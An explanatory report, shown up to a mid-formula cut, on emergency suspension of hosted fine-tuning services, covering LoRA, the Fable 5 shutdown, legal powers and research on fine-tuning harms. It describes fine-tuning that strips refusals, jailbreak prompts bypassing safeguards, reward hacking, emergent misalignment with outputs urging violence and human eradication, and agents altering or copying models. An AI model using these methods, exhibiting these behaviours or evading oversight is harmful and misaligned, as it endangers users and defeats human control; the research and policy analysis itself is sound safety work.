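# What an emergency suspension of closed fine-tuning services would stop

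## Hosted fine-tuning and what a suspension would switch off

In hosted fine-tuning, a company retrains an AI model for a customer but keeps the model on its own servers. The customer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, then uses the retrained model over the internet. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Mistral have all sold such services, mostly to businesses that want a model to follow a house format or work reliably in a narrow field. An emergency suspension would be a decision, by the company or by a government, to stop the service at short notice because someone was using it, or might soon use it, to cause serious harm.

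A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine what text comes out for a given input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and change it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are closed models, meaning their weights stay with OpenAI and its cloud partner Microsoft, while everyone else sends text in and gets text back. Running a finished model this way is called inference. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and do on rented machines what a closed provider does on its own. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, and much of the argument over a suspension depends on that fact.

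Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. The original model is called the base model, and the result is called a derivative. Developers normally give a base model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, by accident or on purpose, and this is the main reason to want a way to suspend fine-tuning services in an emergency.

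A derivative need not be a whole new model. In Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's Foundry cloud platform, Microsoft describes a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In its standard form the method leaves each large table of weights W (d rows, k columns) as it was, and training adjusts only two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). The derivative then computes with

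W′ = W + BA.

For example, if d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. The A and B tables for the whole model make up the adapter. An adapter cannot produce output on its own, since BA is only a correction to W. A provider can therefore serve many customers from one base model by loading a different adapter for each, and it can cut off any one of them by not loading theirs.

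### One job, from upload to answer

A company that wants GPT-4.1 to answer complaints in its own style first writes a file in which each line is a short conversation with an instruction, a customer's message, and the reply the model should have given. Microsoft requires at least ten examples, recommends starting with fifty good ones, and regards hundreds or thousands as best practice. When the company uploads the file, automatic checks confirm that it has the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. These checks do not screen content, so a correctly formatted file of harmful examples would pass them. Microsoft runs safety evaluations later. For instance, when a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model can be deployed only after these evaluations.

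The customer also picks a training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the software compares the model's predictions with the desired reply, one word fragment at a time, and adjusts the adapter to make that reply more likely. Training lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and the y's are the successive fragments of the reply. A variant called direct preference optimization uses pairs of replies and pushes the model towards the one people preferred.

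Reinforcement fine-tuning trains on rewards instead. The file holds tasks, the model attempts them, and a grader gives each attempt a score, R(x, y). Training then raises the average score. Microsoft (2026) explained in its April update on Foundry that the correct answer moves from the conversation to a separate field, which the grader uses. The grader can be a simple text match, a piece of code or another model such as GPT-4.1, and Microsoft suggests starting with only 10 to 100 tasks. It recommends the method for calling software tools correctly, enforcing business rules and extracting data, and advises against it for tone or style. It also warns of reward hacking, where the model learns to score well without doing the task. For misuse, the important difference from supervised training is that the customer only has to be able to score an answer, even if they couldn't write a good one.

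Training takes minutes to hours, plus any time in the queue. Foundry saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the derivative, after each full pass through the data. When the job ends, the three most recent checkpoints are available to deploy. The customer can copy checkpoints to another subscription or use one as the base for a further job. Training and deploying require separate permissions, and an ordinary user may have permission to train but not to deploy.

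Once the customer deploys the derivative, Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting it. The customer's software calls the derivative by a name made up of the base model's name and a job number, and the request runs on Microsoft's servers like any other. If nobody uses the deployment for 15 days, Microsoft deletes it but keeps the derivative, which the customer can deploy again at any time. OpenAI describes a supervised job in much the same way. The customer builds a dataset, uploads it, creates the job and evaluates the result. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user notes that a derivative at OpenAI is also called by a name the job generates, until OpenAI turns it off or the customer deletes it.

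After the customer writes the training file, everything happens on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse the upload, stop the job, withhold the adapter or ignore the request, and "suspension" could mean any of these.

### Three different measures

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described an early version of the idea in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They considered what a developer could do about a model found to be dangerous after release. Drawing on how security teams handle computer break-ins, they drew up a table of possible responses, ranging from blocking individual users, through limits on how often people may use a model and restrictions on its features and uses, to complete shutdown. They include fine-tuning among the features because they worry that retraining might raise a model's ability in some field to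 a dangerous level. In that case, they suggest, developers could remove the function or "retract specific fine-tuned instances".

That row contains two measures, and the table lists withdrawing the base model separately, under shutdown. All three are worth distinguishing because they stop different people.

*Refusing new training jobs* stops the number of derivatives from growing, but customers can still use those already in storage, including any that a malicious customer finished the day before. An order to pause running jobs could still produce new derivatives, while an order to cancel them might not, because pausing a job on Foundry creates a deployable checkpoint if the job has completed at least one training step. An order would also have to cover further training of existing derivatives, which Foundry handles as an ordinary job with a different starting point.

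*Disabling existing derivatives* affects models already in use and is closer to a product recall than to a suspension. The provider has to decide which derivatives to disable, or disable all of them and break every application that depends on one. Taking down the deployment is also not enough, because a customer can redeploy a stored model and may have copied a checkpoint to another subscription.

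*Withdrawing the base model* affects everyone who uses it, most of whom may never have fine-tuned anything. O'Brien and colleagues expected a shutdown to harm users more than targeted restrictions would, possibly including loss of life in some industries, which was one reason they wanted developers to have narrower tools. A provider can withdraw a base model without ending its fine-tuned versions. According to OpenAI's list of retirement dates, *Deprecations*, the old models babbage-002 and davinci-002 were to shut down on 28 September 2026 and their fine-tuned versions on 23 October, 25 days later. Microsoft leaves a much longer gap for some models. The provider must keep the base weights running for an adapter to work, but it can still refuse requests to the base model by name. An emergency order to withdraw a model would therefore need to specify whether its fine-tuned versions must be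 withdrawn too.

In ordinary use the word "suspension" fits the mildest of these measures best: no new jobs, with inference left running.

O'Brien and colleagues also allowed for combinations. A developer might keep fine-tuning open to approved users, such as external auditors, and close it to everybody else. One of their invented scenarios shows how such an exemption could fail. A company facing a wave of attacks considers leaving access open for approved customers and its own testers, but decides against it because attackers with a capable leaked model could break into the approved accounts. A larger limit of the framework is that it excludes open-source models, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. The table therefore shows what a developer can switch off. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to estimate how much harm would remain once people moved to models outside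 the developer's control.

### Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

By late 2026, few closed models were available for hosted fine-tuning, and the number was falling. The table below shows the closed OpenAI models on Microsoft's list, with the date of the version that customers can train. The Microsoft column follows the retirement schedule that Microsoft had published by June 2026, under which only existing customers can keep training a model after its base version retires.

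| Base model | Version date | Trains on | At OpenAI | At Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | examples | no longer on offer by May 2026 | existing customers only from 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | examples, preferences | no longer on offer by May 2026 | existing customers only from 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | examples, preferences | active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | existing customers only from 14 October 2026 |
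| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | examples, preferences | shutdown set for 23 October 2026 | existing customers only from 14 October 2026 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | rewards | shutdown set for 23 October 2026 | existing customers only from 16 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | rewards | not on offer | by approval |

The OpenAI column relies partly on customer reports. Users in the May 2026 forum thread said that OpenAI then offered only the GPT-4.1 models for training on examples and only o4-mini for training on rewards. Their account fits with davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog that advertised Foundry as the only place to continue training those two models. According to the same post, hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens (word fragments) with models derived from the two. These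 figures are a vendor's promotional claim and cover only two models on one platform, but they suggest that customers depend on the service.

GPT-5 is the newest model in the table. In late May 2026, Microsoft's guide listed it as in private preview. Microsoft (2026) announced on 30 May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was moving to "gated" general availability. This means Microsoft supports it as a full product with service guarantees, but each customer must apply for access. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI was directing users of its retiring models to GPT-6 versions, so the closed models that customers could fine-tune were at least a generation behind the newest ones on sale.

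If Microsoft kept to its June schedule, a new customer in December 2026 could have started a job only on GPT-5, of the models in the table, and only with Microsoft's approval. OpenAI had closed fine-tuning to new customers in May. A suspension in December would therefore have fallen almost entirely on accounts the two companies already knew. A hostile user would have needed an older account, a stolen one, or an approved application. A suspension would thus stop fewer people than the phrase "fine-tuning services" implies, though the barrier to new customers is a by-product of retirement schedules and neither company presented it as a safety measure.

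Alongside the GPT models, Foundry's menu includes four that Microsoft labels open-source (Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b), and Microsoft named further models from Meta and Mistral in an overview from May. A stop on fine-tuning closed models would leave these available on the same platform, through the same upload page. Google and Amazon have offered fine-tuning of their own closed models, including Gemini and Nova, and Mistral has run a service for its models. An order addressed only to OpenAI and Microsoft would not cover the services of these three companies.

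### OpenAI's own closure of the service

OpenAI expanded its fine-tuning service for several years before it began to close it. It opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024 and later added reinforcement fine-tuning, which let customers retrain its reasoning models for the first time. In the announcement of that addition, which customers discussed under the title *Fine-tuning updates*, OpenAI reported that an early tester, Accordance, had seen a 40 percent gain on tax and accounting work.

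OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers and stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned before. From 2 July it also refused organisations that had not run inference on a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, so a customer that had trained a model the year before and then left it idle could no longer train another. The remaining customers may create jobs until 6 January 2027, when OpenAI will stop taking new ones. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. A customer in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quoted an email from the company with the same January date and the same promise about inference.

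This is a planned commercial closure. OpenAI gave active customers eight months' notice, and its announcement doesn't tie the decision to an incident or a threat. Customers on the forum guessed that the reasons were cost and a shortage of chips. Still, the closure resembles a suspension in the narrow sense, because OpenAI refuses training but leaves inference alone. Its first step also shows that OpenAI can turn away a whole class of customers on the day it tells them.

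The promise about inference lasts only as long as the base model. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October 2026, before training ends. As of early August it had set no date for those of GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. It normally gives at least six months' notice before removing a generally available model, but gives less when "safety or compliance concerns" require a faster timeline.

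OpenAI showed no sign of reversing course over the summer. In late August it still carried the wind-down notice at the top of its guide to supervised fine-tuning, telling existing users that they could train "for the coming months". Its October list of retirements repeated the rule that derivatives of the listed models are retired with their base models. Microsoft did not mention fine-tuning in any headline or summary on its Foundry blog between 24 September and 5 November 2026, but this is only weak evidence that it had not added a major new model.

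After 6 January 2027, OpenAI's own self-serve platform will have no new fine-tuning jobs for an order to stop. Microsoft will continue to offer fine-tuning of OpenAI's models for somewhat longer. Under the June schedule, it will let existing customers train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027. Microsoft had set the GPT-5 base model to retire on 6 February 2027, and its general commitment to keep training open lasts only until that date.

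## Who can order a suspension and how fast it would take effect

A company can suspend its fine-tuning service on its own authority, much as OpenAI stopped accepting new customers in May 2026. A government cannot suspend the service directly, because the provider or its cloud partner owns the servers, the accounts and the software that accepts jobs. The government has to order the company to suspend the service and wait for it to act.

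On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The instruction applied to finished models rather than fine-tuning, but it had to pass from the government to the developer and then to cloud companies and resellers, as an order on fine-tuning would.

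### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a small group of partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of their report.

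Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running when a formal letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts its arrival at 5:21 pm.

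Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. IsDown (2026), a site that collects outage notices, logged the company's notice at 00:50 UTC, or 8:50 pm in Washington, and Fortune (2026) reported that both models were offline by 10 pm. The shutdown therefore took between three and a half and five hours from the letter, and up to nine from the phone call. In some accounts, the 90-minute deadline ran from the letter instead of the call. If they are right, Anthropic posted its notice about two hours late, though it may have cut access sooner.

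Anthropic could not cut off all access by itself, because many customers reached the models through other companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) timed that notice at 1:26 am on 13 June without giving a time zone. If the time is also UTC, AWS followed Anthropic by 36 minutes. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across its Copilot coding assistant the same day. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes customers' requests on to AI models, took longer to tell its customers. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) timed Netlify's first notice of failing requests at 4:25 am Eastern Time, about eleven hours after the letter.

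Companies further down the chain had to find their own connections to the suspended models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check for model aliases, automatic fallbacks and outside services that might still send requests to a suspended model.

Restoring access took much longer. Commerce let certain trusted partners return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July. It promised its cloud partners' customers only that access would follow as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a working test on Amazon's platform the same day.

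### Queued and half-finished training jobs

Suspending fine-tuning would mean closing fewer access routes than suspending a finished model. Requests to a finished model can come from a coding tool, a gateway or a customer's own product, but a training job on an OpenAI model has to start on either OpenAI's platform or Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI would need Microsoft to close the Foundry route, much as Anthropic needed AWS.

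Providers also know more about fine-tuning customers than about chat users, and Microsoft approves each customer for GPT-5 training individually. Under an order like Lutnick's, that might not save any customer from suspension, because a provider may know where a company is incorporated but not the nationality of every employee who has permission to train. Unless customers could confirm their employees' nationalities within hours, the provider would probably cut off all of them, as Anthropic did.

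The June case, however, is a poor guide to how quickly a fine-tuning suspension would work. Cutting access to a model stops the use that worries the provider, but a training job takes minutes to hours and leaves a derivative behind. Had Lutnick's letter concerned fine-tuning, a customer who started a short job at 5:21 pm could have had a finished derivative before Anthropic posted its notice at 8:50. A customer who heard about the morning's talks would have had most of a working day to train one.

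A provider would therefore have to refuse new jobs first, then hold the queue, then deal with jobs already running. If it cancelled the running jobs, honest customers would lose some hours of training, but they would keep their files and could submit them again. Pausing the jobs is riskier, because a pause on Foundry can create deployable checkpoints. A gentler choice is to let running jobs finish and withhold the results until someone has reviewed them, which seems feasible because Foundry already treats training and deployment as separate permissions. OpenAI offers no precedent, because its wind-down notice ends the creation of jobs but gives no rule for those still in the queue.

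### US export controls

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations. In such a letter, the Commerce Department confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreign national in the world.

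The regulations probably do not stretch that far. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it. Weights fit the law best, but users of a hosted model never receive them. Outputs might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something already on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Controlling access is the hardest to justify, and Lutnick's published letter names the models themselves and no particular outputs.

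Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access counts as a "release" of technology, which Commerce must show to control what a foreign national receives inside the United States. Commerce held in its 2016 rule-making that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. It could answer that access amounts to release in the end, because a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the replies. The essay finds this weak, since the regulations also exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the same rule, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Lutnick had also cited a section about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, to support a ban on all foreigners. An affected company sued on 23 June, and Commerce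 lifted the controls a week later.

Commerce could write a letter about fine-tuning alone, because the department chooses which kinds of transaction require a licence. The legal doubt would remain, because the adapter stays on the provider's servers and the customer receives no weights. Export controls also restrict only foreign persons, so an American with bad intentions could lawfully go on training. In June the restriction ended up covering Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its domestic ones. A fine-tuning provider with better records might keep serving domestic customers, and the suspension would then miss any attacker among them.

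The government may not need to send a letter. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in an evening has good reason to agree when officials ask. Companies would probably put up little resistance to a quiet request to close a fine-tuning service, since it earns far less than a flagship model.

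### European and Chinese powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the power to demand risk reduction looks broad enough to cover it, and closing one function is milder than withdrawing a model. This route is slow, because the Commission must first evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. It may also open a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, and the article sets no emergency timetable. A request would bind only the model's provider, and only for the European market, so OpenAI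 would again have to get Microsoft to comply. The power does cover Mistral, which is French.

China has more of an emergency response plan than a way to suspend services quickly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines for generative AI services that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out four phases: preparing for incidents, watching for early signs, responding, and repairing the damage. The incidents covered include AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and model tampering, and a malicious customer could use fine-tuning for any of these.

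A Chinese provider could therefore treat a wave of hostile training jobs as an incident and respond by closing the service. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, however, the guidelines cover how providers should prepare and react, and give regulators no separate power to halt fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues consider China's emergency preparedness for AI underdeveloped and want developers to commit in advance to specific measures at specific levels of dangerous capability. Such a commitment could cover fine-tuning, but it would not affect the closed models of OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Mistral unless those companies made similar ones.

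### What contracts promise

Customers have little contractual protection against a sudden stop. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. If safety or compliance requires faster action, it promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible", which in an emergency could be none. These periods cover the retirement of models, and OpenAI didn't apply them when it closed fine-tuning to new customers.

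AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the model's end of life as no sooner than 9 June 2027, a year after launch, but Amazon's customers lost access to it after three days. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that ordinary contracts grant credits for short outages and allow termination after long ones, but rarely provide for an interruption like this one, which lasted 18 days and was ordered by the government. They recommend clauses on notice, reduced fees and help with moving to another model. Such clauses would settle who bears the cost but would hardly slow a suspension.

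### Stopping one provider or all of them

In June, customers who lost access to Fable could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models, and some turned to open-weight models. Fine-tuning customers can move just as easily, because they keep the training file. The file may need reformatting, but another provider can have a derivative ready within a day. The new model will behave a little differently. Competitors also have reason to help, and Microsoft courted OpenAI's fine-tuning customers during the wind-down.

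A hostile customer can switch providers even more easily than an ordinary one, because he has no product to keep consistent. A company that suspends its service alone therefore loses business and prevents only the misuse that can't move to another provider, so each provider has good reason to wait for the others.

A joint suspension would have to start everywhere at the same hour, or customers would rush to the last open service. The providers would need one definition of a new job, including whether it covers further training of an existing derivative, and a common rule for jobs already in the queue. They would also have to agree on when to reopen, because the first to do so would take the others' customers. If they made exceptions for approved users, they would need to share the names of accounts they had refused. Competitors who agree to stop selling a service also risk antitrust liability,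 so the providers would want a government order or at least government approval.

Governments could supply part of this. Commerce could send OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon identical letters on the same evening, and the Commission could approach Mistral. What happened in June doesn't suggest that they would, since Rozenshtein noted reports that the US government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The scale could help those companies agree that an emergency exists, but it doesn't commit any of them to stop a service.

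### The missing trigger

All of this assumes that somebody knows when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human oversight should set off an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks lacked a consistent approach to escalation. The June dispute exposed the same gap for misuse by people. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the Amazon finding enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic called it routine defensive work, and reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the attack demonstration.

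The scale that Anthropic proposed afterwards would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge. Still, if the government had accepted the scale beforehand, it could have argued about the score and not only about whether to trust the company. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. According to Spencer Fane, he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

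Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closest to a rule for when to act. He proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, modelled on the halts that stop stock trading in a crash, and deliberate, authorised escalation against an AI system that resists control. For drastic measures such as shutting down networks or power, he suggests that the threshold would "ideally" be set at roughly the damage that the measure itself would cause. Applied to fine-tuning, his reasoning favours a low threshold, because a few days without new training jobs would harm far fewer people than a network shutdown. A provider could automate the suspension by halting new jobs whenever an unusually high share of recently fine-tuned models failed their safety evaluations.

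But a circuit breaker needs a measurement to trigger it, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection, verification and international coordination out of his framework. Existing reporting duties would not fill the gap quickly. Zhang and colleagues list a 24-hour reporting limit in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. In five days, a customer could train a derivative, deploy it and use it many times before any official heard of the breach.

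## The harms that pass through a hosted fine-tuning service

A suspension can prevent a harm only if the harm depends on a training job that has not yet finished. Four kinds of job could matter in an emergency. A customer might train away a model's refusals on purpose, or weaken its safety training without noticing. Someone might teach a model a new dangerous skill. And an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, might use the service to alter or copy a model.

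Much misuse of AI involves no fine-tuning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people using AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, and state-associated groups using them to assist in cyber operations. A fraudster who asks for a polite payment reminder sends the same request as an honest business. The request gives no grounds for refusal, so fine-tuning would gain him little. Suspending the fine-tuning service would not reduce this kind of misuse.

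### Removing refusals on purpose

In 2023, a customer could remove nearly all of a closed model's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues assembled 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a small set of harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8 percent to 91.8 percent. The fine-tuned model still did ordinary tasks well.

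People can also use prompts to get an untuned model to answer requests it would normally refuse, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable in June 2026. But a prompt that works on one request may fail on the next, and the provider can block the technique once it learns of it. A model fine-tuned to remove its refusals answers plainly every time until the provider disables it. Someone who wants a single answer may manage with prompts, so fine-tuning matters most to someone who wants reliable help at scale, for example through software that sends thousands of requests.

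Fine-tuning a model does not change how the provider monitors customers' use of it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) put harmful test questions to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. During the testing, OpenAI emailed them to say it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions on that subject.

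Providers can also check the fine-tuning job itself. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI stated in its release notes for GPT-3.5 fine-tuning that it screened training data. Microsoft runs safety evaluations on paused jobs, and Fraser and colleagues saw a safety evaluation in the log of their OpenAI jobs in June 2025. In published tests, researchers have still got harmful training past providers' screening. OpenAI learned of the 2023 results before they were published, so its current checks may be stronger.

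A provider that controls the training can also add examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into the harmful training set, the harmfulness rate was 23.0 percent instead of 91.8. A closed service could do this to every job, whether or not the customer wanted it. But 23 percent is still more than ten times the original model's rate, so the measure weakens an attack but does not prevent it.

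A suspension would work better than either measure against an attacker who had not yet trained a model, because he could not start a job. But one short job can be enough to remove refusals, so an attacker with an eligible account has good reason to train early and store the result.

### Weakening safety training by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless data, using two public collections of everyday instructions and answers called Alpaca and Dolly. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and one pass through Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The rate for Meta's Llama 2 rose from below 1 percent to 16.1 percent with Alpaca and 12.1 percent with Dolly. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political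 campaigning were consistently among those where safety declined most.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be useful may work against its tendency to refuse. They also found that larger learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, so carelessly chosen settings can add to the problem.

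Later experiments on open-weight models found the same loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models from Meta and Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times, and the models complied with substantially more harmful requests in every case. The Meta model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers to the same questions, so most of the loss came from the new content rather than the training process. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a severe loss of safety after training on just 100 harmless examples. Two specially aligned versions of Llama 3 had answered none of the harmful test requests, but after this training they answered 59.6 and 85.7 percent. Their other abilities declined much less. That experiment adjusted every weight in the model, while Foundry trains only an adapter, but Fraser and colleagues used adapters and still found a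 loss.

Screening the training file cannot solve this problem, because the file contains nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about toxicity filters in general. A provider has to test the fine-tuned model or protect the model during training.

OpenAI may already moderate fine-tuned models with some success. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful than the base model. They suspected that OpenAI moderated the model during training or afterwards, but they couldn't tell which. This was one outside test of one small model, but it is more recent than the GPT-3.5 test and had the opposite result, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what a closed service produces now.

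Customers of a closed service can do little to repair a model damaged by fine-tuning. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty repair methods, which patch the weights, constrain the training, train the model to forget harmful content or steer it while it runs. They argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to use them. On a hosted service, the customer chooses the data but the provider holds the weights and runs the training, so only the provider can use most of these methods.

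Accidental harm is a weak reason for an emergency suspension. It builds up across many fine-tuned models, and the people exposed to it are using models already in service, such as the tutoring chatbot for school pupils that Qi and colleagues imagine. Suspending new fine-tuning jobs would leave that chatbot running. It would also push honest customers towards open-weight models, where the loss of safety is best documented.

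### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow training does more than weaken refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they trained it to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including advice to use violence to make quick money and arguments for eradicating humanity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

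The study's best-known figure is that 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Betley's team used two main controls. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not itself the cause. The team also found no broad misalignment in a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This suggested that the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their flaws. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data did misbehave when the test questions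 resembled its training material.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a cause inside the model. They trained a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions made such answers rarer. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from its original training text.

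Other researchers put more weight on the intent the data implies, or on the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models, data and settings.

#### How well the finding has held up

Two groups have reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues got stronger effects by training it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, while good advice on the same subjects left the model aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found increases on all six of their tests, the largest being 23.1 percentage points on deception.

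Results are mixed among open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code twice each, with different random starting values. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. They are the flagships of the two largest families, and each has more than 200 billion weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a small effect in Qwen2.5-32B. After training on insecure code, 2.1 percent of the model's answers in its normal chat format were misaligned, compared with about zero after training on secure code.

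Domingues and colleagues ran the widest comparison of training data, with 13 datasets on eight open models. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they computed

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

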